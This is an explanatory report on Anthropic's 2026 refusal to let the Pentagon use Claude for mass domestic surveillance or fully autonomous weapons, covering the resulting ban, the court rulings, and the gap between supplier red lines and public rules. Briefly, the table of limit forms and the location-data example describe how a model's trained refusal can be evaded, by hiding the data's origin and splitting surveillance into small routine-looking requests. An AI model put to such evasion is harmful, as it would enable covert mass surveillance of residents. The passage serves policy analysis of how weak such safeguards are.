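# Corporate red lines and public rules for military AI: the debate after the Anthropic–Pentagon injunction

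## The refusal, the ban and the court rulings

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that sells access to its Claude models. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. President Donald Trump's administration, which calls the department the Department of War, responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products and declaring the company a risk to national security. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked those measures while the company's lawsuit went on.

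The case started a debate among commentators over whether a company's red lines can substitute for public rules on military AI, and whether a company should draw such lines at all. A red line here is a use of its product that a supplier refuses to allow, whatever the customer offers. A public rule is a statute, military directive, treaty or other limit set by a public body. The fullest account of the events is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling in which Judge Rita Lin set out the mostly undisputed facts.

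### The contract and the ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic attached a usage policy to these models, a list of things the customer agrees not to do. The Pentagon's list was shorter than the commercial one. It let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited the two uses that later caused the break. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

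For two years, nobody objected to this. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the two restrictions by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not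 written surveillance law with AI in mind. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put the clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

A dispute over a military operation made things worse. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and he took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court file that link the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and name the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found nothing in the file to show whether the executive was concerned about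 the law, morality or whether Claude could do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier from military systems and from contractors' work on them. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that these threats are inconsistent, since a company can hardly be both indispensable to national security and a danger to it.

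Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access that Hegseth wanted.

### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, except that the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also went further than Trump by saying that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.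 Taken literally, that would have covered work unrelated to military contracts, such as a firm that sells boots to the army using Claude for its payroll.

The Treasury, the State Department, Health and Human Services and other agencies quickly cut off access or began to do so, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers wrote to express alarm. The company estimated its possible loss for 2026 at several billion dollars.

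The formal paperwork came after the posts. On 2 March Michael finished a four-page memorandum arguing that a large AI model is a "black box", that Anthropic could disable it or change its behavior in the middle of a war, and that the company had grown hostile, particularly in the press. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet on the morning of 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and thought the two sides were "very close here". Lin found that hard to reconcile with his memorandum.

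### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic, which the company had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that the global market in computer equipment had left the Pentagon open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar terms, but the differences proved very important.

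| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Northern District of California (Lin) | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

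*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company that receives an exclusion notice under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress gave no other court the power to review such an exclusion. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, and it challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company before Lin in California.

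### The injunction of 26 March

Lin ruled first, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. A preliminary injunction blocks a measure while the lawsuit against it is decided, and a judge grants one only if the plaintiff looks likely to win. Lin found that Anthropic was likely to win on three grounds. The government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. It had probably violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by imposing the penalty without first giving Anthropic notice and a chance to answer. And Hegseth had probably exceeded the authority that Congress gave him in section 3252.

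The injunction suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's business ban and the section 3252 designation. Lin put the injunction on hold for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

Lin's injunction only restored the parties' positions from before the posts of 27 February, so the Pentagon remained free to stop buying from Anthropic. She did not order it to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The injunction also did not cover the section 4713 designation, which was not before her. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

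### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case proceeded. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied the request on 8 April. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and weighed the harm to each side without deciding the merits. Anthropic would probably lose money that it could never recover, but the judges saw signs that Anthropic's refusal had also been good for its business (Amodei had told staff that the public saw them as heroes). They gave more weight to the harm of making the military keep an unwanted AI supplier during an active conflict.

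From April, one designation was suspended and the other was in force. The one in force was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

The judges also told both sides to address in their briefs whether Anthropic can affect how its models work before or after delivering them. At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas explained his interest in the question, saying it hardly mattered whether one looked at the current model or the next one because the technology would be "totally different" within three months. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The panel was visibly split at the hearing, four months before it ruled.

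### Lin's final ruling in August

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in a summary judgment, a decision made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The exceptions were a claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

By then the government's case about sabotage had narrowed. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. A deployed model does not change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company, and the Pentagon pointed to Anthropic's conduct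 in the press.

Lin considered that close to an admission. A company that claims retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalty. The government must then prove that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. Anthropic showed the motive with the posts of 27 February, which were full of complaints about rhetoric and ideology, and with Michael's memorandum, which lists the company's public statements among the reasons its "risk level escalated". The government did not prove that it would have acted regardless of the speech. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the threat of a designation first came up after newspapers had reported the dispute.

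Lin's strongest evidence was a government filing in which the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the military. If the Pentagon feared this, Lin reasoned, signing the all-lawful-uses clause would not have protected the company, so its refusal to sign cannot be the whole explanation.

She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires, and that section 3252 does not let a Secretary bar contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. The government's continuing talks with Anthropic about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, also weakened its case, because officials do not usually seek help from a company they suspect of sabotage. Still, Lin repeated that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor. Michigan Public's *Judge says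 Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

The majority's reading of the statute depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implies ill intent, because Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority gave it its plain dictionary meaning, to arrange or control something skillfully, and read "deny", another verb in the definition, as simply declining to grant. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes the sentence that decided the case: what counts is "*what* Anthropic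 does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that shapes its model to withhold some function from the Pentagon is a supply-chain risk even if its motives are noble, and the majority said it had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's were.

The majority answered the remaining objection, that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, by pointing to future versions. Anthropic forms Claude's behavior through training, each new version gives it another opportunity to do so, and the military cannot go on using models "trapped in amber", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes from the opinion. Lin had also considered new versions, and had asked why the Pentagon's own tests would not catch a hidden change. But if intent does not matter, it also does not matter whether the change is hidden, because a test that reveals a refusal still leaves the Pentagon without the function it wanted. The majority's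 fear is therefore more modest than the sabotage in Michael's memorandum, but harder for any company with a usage policy to dispel.

The majority dealt briefly with the other statutory and procedural points. It said Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude to find a milder measure. It also said any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had given him its objections afterwards and he had rejected them on 3 June.

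The two courts considered much the same events but reached opposite conclusions on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument, which relies mostly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon hired it anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he rejected the clause. The majority concluded that the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal, not its advocacy, and treated the complaint about contract terms as the substance of Hegseth's post, despite the insults in it.

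The dates cannot show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal or to his public criticism, because his statement of 26 February was both. Two differences between the cases help explain why the courts split. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, whereas Lin, once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial motive, required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. Lin was also judging harsher measures. A ban across the whole government and a boycott by every military contractor look much more like punishment than the only measure before the D.C. Circuit, a decision to keep one product out of the Pentagon's own supply chain.

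Henderson dissented on the statute and so did not reach the question of speech. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words listed beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so should mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found the same purpose in the legislative history. A supplier that writes its restrictions into a contract and openly keeps to them does not fit that meaning. The majority's reading treats enforcing a restriction as manipulation. She reasoned that this would make a contractor a security risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. Whoever replaces Anthropic would then have to accept the Secretary's terms or face the same designation.

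The two rulings are legally compatible. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. It held only that her reading did not apply to the 2018 law, whose definition is broader.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warns that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson on method, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse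 (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So far, the courts have decided how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. The Pentagon may stop buying from the supplier and, under section 4713, may keep its product out of contractors' work for the military, unless the full D.C. Circuit rules otherwise. Under Lin's ruling, the government may not punish the supplier for its public criticism with a ban across all federal agencies and a commercial boycott. No judge has ruled on whether an AI model should choose whom to kill or sift through Americans' data, or on whether a company, the Pentagon or Congress should set the limits. Lin began her March opinion by calling that disagreement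 an important public debate, but her rulings and the D.C. Circuit's concern only what the government did to Anthropic.

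## Suppliers' red lines and public rules for military AI

A supplier's red line is a restriction it will not drop for a better price or to keep a valued customer. Most of the restrictions that Anthropic brought to its talks with the Pentagon turned out to be negotiable, and only the two it refused to give up were red lines.

A red line rules out a kind of use, not a particular operation, and it covers only the supplier's own product. If the Pentagon uses a rival's model for something Anthropic prohibits, it has not crossed Anthropic's red line. A public rule on the same subject would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

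### Anthropic's two limits

Amodei (2026) called the two uses "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included either use and should not include them now.

Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but he considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He explained that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a powerful model can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for very large numbers of people. Where such surveillance is legal, Amodei wrote, "this is only because the law has not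 yet caught up" with AI.

He objected to much less in the case of weapons. He defined the forbidden ones as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging ...". He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to American defense. But he said that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly sell a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He also said that such weapons need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

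By Amodei's reasoning, the weapons limit should lapse once models are reliable enough and proper oversight is in place. He gave no test for either condition, such as a maximum error rate or an outside evaluator, so Anthropic would decide for itself when to lift the limit. Models are improving quickly, so it may face that decision soon.

More capable models would strengthen the case against mass surveillance because they make better surveillance tools. New legislation might address part of Amodei's complaint, since he blamed the law for lagging behind, but he did not promise to drop the limit if Congress acted.

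Neither phrase is precise. Amodei did not say how many people make surveillance "mass", or whether "domestic" refers to where people live or to their citizenship. Anthropic also varied the wording. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing "mass surveillance of Americans". That wording excludes a German student in Boston and includes an American living in Berlin, while "domestic" would do the opposite if it refers to where people live. As Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning either, and people routinely confuse several types of weapon that the Pentagon distinguishes.

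### Four forms of a supplier's limit

A supplier can put a red line into effect in four ways, and it often uses several at once.

| Form | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can see it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Supplier and customer | Both, by agreement | The two parties, and often nobody else | A legal claim, or the end of the contract |
| Published usage policy | Supplier | Supplier, unless a contract fixes the terms | Anyone | A warning or loss of access |
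| Refusal trained into the model | Supplier | Supplier, by training a new version | Nobody directly; users and testers find it when the model refuses | The model does not do the task, unless the user finds a way around the refusal |
| Control over where and how the model runs | Whoever operates the servers | The same operator | The operator, and customers to the extent it tells them | The operator blocks the request or cuts off the user |

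A contract clause has the most legal force, but a supplier can enforce it only after learning of a breach. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it depended on the Pentagon to comply or on someone to report a breach.

A usage policy binds a customer only once the customer accepts it. Most customers accept it when they sign up, and the supplier can revise it later. The Pentagon's version worked much more like a contract clause, and the dispute in early 2026 was over whether the next agreement would keep its terms.

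A model trained to refuse a prohibited task can enforce a limit without anyone having to report a breach. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic had imposed its two limits both in the contract and through safeguards built into Claude. Judge Lin nonetheless found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The most likely explanation is that the safeguards made Claude decline some requests but did not reliably block either prohibited use. A model has only the text and files it is given, and these may not reveal what the user will do with the answer.

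Training is also the form that hurt Anthropic most in court, because the D.C. Circuit majority based its argument on the company's power to shape its next model.

In practice, a supplier's strongest form of control is over the servers that run its model, and Anthropic has used it against other customers. Amodei wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had shut down state-sponsored cyberattacks that abused Claude. A supplier can do this only if it or a cooperating partner runs the model. Anthropic had no such control over the copies it delivered to the Pentagon.

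### Three kinds of public rule

| Rule | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can see it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, by the same process | Anyone, though agencies may keep their interpretations secret | A court can block the conduct; some breaches are crimes |
| Military directive | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, sometimes on the president's orders | Anyone, if the Pentagon releases it; its application is mostly secret | Discipline within the chain of command, or a refusal to approve a system |
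| Law of armed conflict | States, through treaties and established practice | States, acting together | Anyone; most targeting decisions are secret | Court-martial or a war crimes trial; the state may owe reparations |

Statutes are the hardest of these for the executive to escape, but someone has to bring a case to enforce them. A person who suspects that an intelligence agency has analyzed their data must usually show a court that the agency probably did so, which is difficult when the program is secret.

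The law of armed conflict applies whatever weapon a soldier uses. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians. They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. These duties fall on people, so a commander who launches a weapon remains responsible for judging whether the attack meets them.

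No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but decisions there require consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban. The US government does not support one. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Amodei disputed whether current AI systems are reliable, but he did not dispute that reliable ones could have these benefits.

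### The January memorandum and the all-lawful-uses clause

Hegseth set out the clause on 9 January 2026 in a six-page AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). Most of the memorandum is about speed. He wanted an "AI-first" military and started seven projects to lead this change. One was GenAI.mil, a platform that would give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Suppliers would have to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release.

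Hegseth and Amodei disagreed about safety as well as about who was in charge. Amodei thought current models were too unreliable to be given certain jobs yet. Hegseth accepted imperfect models in order to stay ahead of rivals, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend).

The clause comes near the end, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This second order concerns usage policies, but a model trained to refuse what such a policy prohibits would frustrate the order just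 as much as the policy itself.

Under the clause, current law replaces the supplier's list. The clause stops covering a practice if Congress bans it and covers it again if Congress repeals the ban, and the supplier has no say in either change. In doubtful cases, the Pentagon's own lawyers, rather than the supplier, decide first what is lawful. A supplier that disagreed would have to learn of the use before it could object.

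It is also unclear whether "lawful" includes compliance with the Pentagon's own policies. A use might break a directive without breaking any statute, and a supplier that relies on a directive when it accepts the clause is relying on a rule the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. In the same memorandum, Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". He did not mention Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, but that directive has its own waiver procedure.

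Trump extended this approach to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers therefore cannot control the servers for such systems. They also cannot add a new refusal in an update without the government's approval, although they could still propose one.

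Trump also directed agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to the White House. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower, because it requires repeated conduct and its ban on interference concerns a supplier's power over a working system. A company that asks for a contract clause but cannot switch anything off might not be covered, though few suppliers will want to test this after what happened to Anthropic.

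Trump barred national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and made commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC dismissed such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Amodei objected to surveillance that the law allows, which a ban on unlawful surveillance does not prohibit.

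### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US military is not required to keep a human "in the loop" for every use of force, though many people believe it is. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that even Pentagon officials cite this nonexistent requirement. The Congressional Research Service likewise states that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

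The policy that does exist is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012. Its categories depend on what the human operator does, however simple or advanced the machine:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A guided missile that homes in on a chosen ship is one example.
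- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- A lethal autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

All autonomous weapons must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of judgment. Human judgment here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even if they don't control it manually. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular area at a particular time has exercised some judgment, even if nobody chose the individual target.

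The stricter requirement is senior review. An autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. Before the military fields it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. If later changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it outside what the officials approved, it needs both reviews again.

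Some weapons are exempt from this process, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need".

The directive's testing rules come close to Amodei's concern about reliability. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intend, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Changes made through machine learning require new testing. The directive sets no general pass mark for reliability and instead has the research under secretary oversee minimum thresholds.

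The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or mines, and it is unclear how it applies to software. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition. In a modern force, the important choices may happen earlier, in software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns a drone to each. Such software can be an autonomous weapon under the directive's own functional test. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to write this into the definition, because otherwise reviewers may examine the drone and miss the program that chose its target.

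Outsiders can learn little about how the process works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. Congress gets more information because successive editions of the NDAA, the annual defense policy law, have required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, submit an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reporting requirements do not require the Pentagon to keep the directive.

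The directive may soon change. In his June memorandum, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and told him to then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline was in early September. In early December, the January 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. Trump asked for an update that respects the chain of command and fits his policy of faster adoption, but did not say whether to keep the senior reviews or the words "appropriate levels of human judgment".

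### What surveillance law covered

Surveillance has no single equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The rules in force in February 2026 came from the Constitution, several statutes and the agencies' internal procedures, and most of them concerned how the government obtains information.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant for a search. For decades the courts held that people lose most of this protection for records they hand to a business, such as a bank or a phone company. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had used a court order to compel phone companies to hand over months of a suspect's location records, and the Court held that they needed a warrant instead, because such records reveal so much about a person's private life. The Court called its decision narrow, and by February 2026 it had not decided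 whether the government also needs a warrant to buy similar data.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, governs surveillance for foreign intelligence. To wiretap someone inside the United States, the government normally has to persuade a special court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person, and they also collect Americans' messages to those foreigners. Buying data from a broker involves no interception, so agencies have treated it as outside FISA's main requirements.

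Much of what brokers sell comes from ordinary phone apps, which pass a device's location to advertising companies. Amodei noted that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns and that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice. The Pentagon's manual for its intelligence units, DoD Manual 5240.01, treats information the public can buy as publicly available. A unit may collect such information about Americans if it needs it for an authorized mission. When the data are unusually extensive or sensitive, the head of the unit or a delegate must decide whether to collect them.

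The gap Amodei had in mind is that most of the legal checks apply when the government acquires data, and far fewer apply when an analyst does something new with data the government already holds. That mattered less when it took a team of analysts weeks to reconstruct one person's life from scattered records. One legal argument would close the gap without new legislation. Some judges have reasoned that combining many harmless facts about a person can itself amount to a search, and parts of *Carpenter* lend some support to that view. Until the Supreme Court applies this reasoning to purchased data, government lawyers can reasonably advise that no warrant is necessary.

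### Example one: a city's location data

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit is assigned to protect a naval base from foreign spies. It buys a month of phone location data for the surrounding city. Each row contains a device code, coordinates and a time. An analyst asks Claude to merge the rows with other files the unit has bought, work out where each device spends the night, match the addresses to names and list who meets whom.

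The broker sold the data willingly, so *Carpenter* does not clearly require a warrant, and since nobody intercepted a communication, the unit does not need a FISA order. Counterintelligence is an authorized mission, and the data were on sale to the public. Because of the volume of data, the decision would probably go to the head of the unit, who could approve it. A court might rule that the Fourth Amendment forbids the practice, but under the law in February 2026 the analyst could probably go ahead. The law of armed conflict does not protect the residents of an American city in peacetime, and Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons.

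An all-lawful-uses clause would therefore permit the request. Trump's June memorandum would also permit it, because the surveillance would be lawful and, once the head of the unit had signed, authorized.

Anthropic's limit forbids the analyst's request, or at least should. Amodei described the danger as assembling scattered, purchased data into a picture of people's lives, and the analyst is asking for exactly that, about a whole city in which hardly anyone is under suspicion. The unit could answer that its purpose is counterintelligence, which Amodei supports. A contract that uses only the words "mass domestic surveillance" leaves room to argue about whether the unit's purpose or its method matters more.

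The other forms of the limit would help little. Claude would receive columns of codes and coordinates, and the analyst would not have to mention that they belonged to Americans or came from a broker. The analyst could also divide the work into small requests that each looked like routine data processing. The model would run on the government's network, where Anthropic could not see or block the requests. In practice, the limit would hold only if the unit respected the contract.

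The law and the red line agree if the facts are slightly different. Both allow the analyst to track one phone that belongs to a suspected foreign agent, and both forbid the unit to listen to the residents' calls without a court order.

### Example two: a drone that picks its own target

Most military drones need a constant radio link to an operator, which an enemy can jam. Bondar and Mande report that drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that a single strike by a small drone can require a team of three to six people. A drone that could finish its mission alone would solve the problems of jamming and crew size.

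Suppose a crew launches such a drone toward a stretch of road where the commander expects enemy armored vehicles. After jamming cuts the link, the drone's software, running a version of Claude, finds a vehicle, classifies it as a military target and attacks. The commander chose the road, the time and the type of target, but no human chose that specific vehicle.

The law of armed conflict does not require a person to select each target. When software picks a target on a road, the attack can be lawful if the road is empty of civilians and the commander has good reason to trust the software. If the road is full of buses and refugees, the attack may well be unlawful, and having a human pilot pick the target would not make it any more lawful.

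Under Directive 3000.09 this drone is an autonomous weapon, and no exemption applies because it is attacking, not defending a base or vehicle. It needs both rounds of senior approval, unless the deputy secretary waives them. It must also stay within the area and time the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator, and with the link jammed it can only break off. A drone that passes the reviews and respects these constraints complies with the directive, and the commander's decisions about place, time and target can count as the appropriate level of human judgment. An all-lawful-uses clause would then let the Pentagon use Claude in it.

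Anthropic's limit forbids using its model in fully autonomous weapons, however many officials have approved the weapon. Amodei said that such weapons need proper oversight that does not exist today. The Pentagon can reasonably point to the review process it has had since 2012, which includes testing rules and requires senior officials to sign off. Amodei did not explain what that process lacks. The best argument for his position is that a general procedure does not show that a particular model is reliable enough, and that the officials who run the process can waive it. The Pentagon could answer that it tests each weapon and knows more about weapons than Anthropic does. To settle the matter, somebody would have to measure how often the model misidentifies targets under jamming, in bad weather and against decoys, and then say what error rate is acceptable. Neither side has published such a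 standard.

Training the model to refuse would again be a weak barrier, because sorting vehicles in video is much the same task in a traffic survey as in a strike. Once the drone has lost its communications link, nobody can intervene.

If the operator picks the vehicle before the link fails and the drone only steers itself to it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. It needs no senior review, and Amodei's statement endorses partially autonomous weapons like this one. If the link holds and an operator watches the drone choose its own targets and can call off the attack, the public directive is stricter than Amodei's position. It still requires senior review because the drone is used offensively, whereas Amodei objected to taking humans out of the loop "entirely", and here the operator remains in it.

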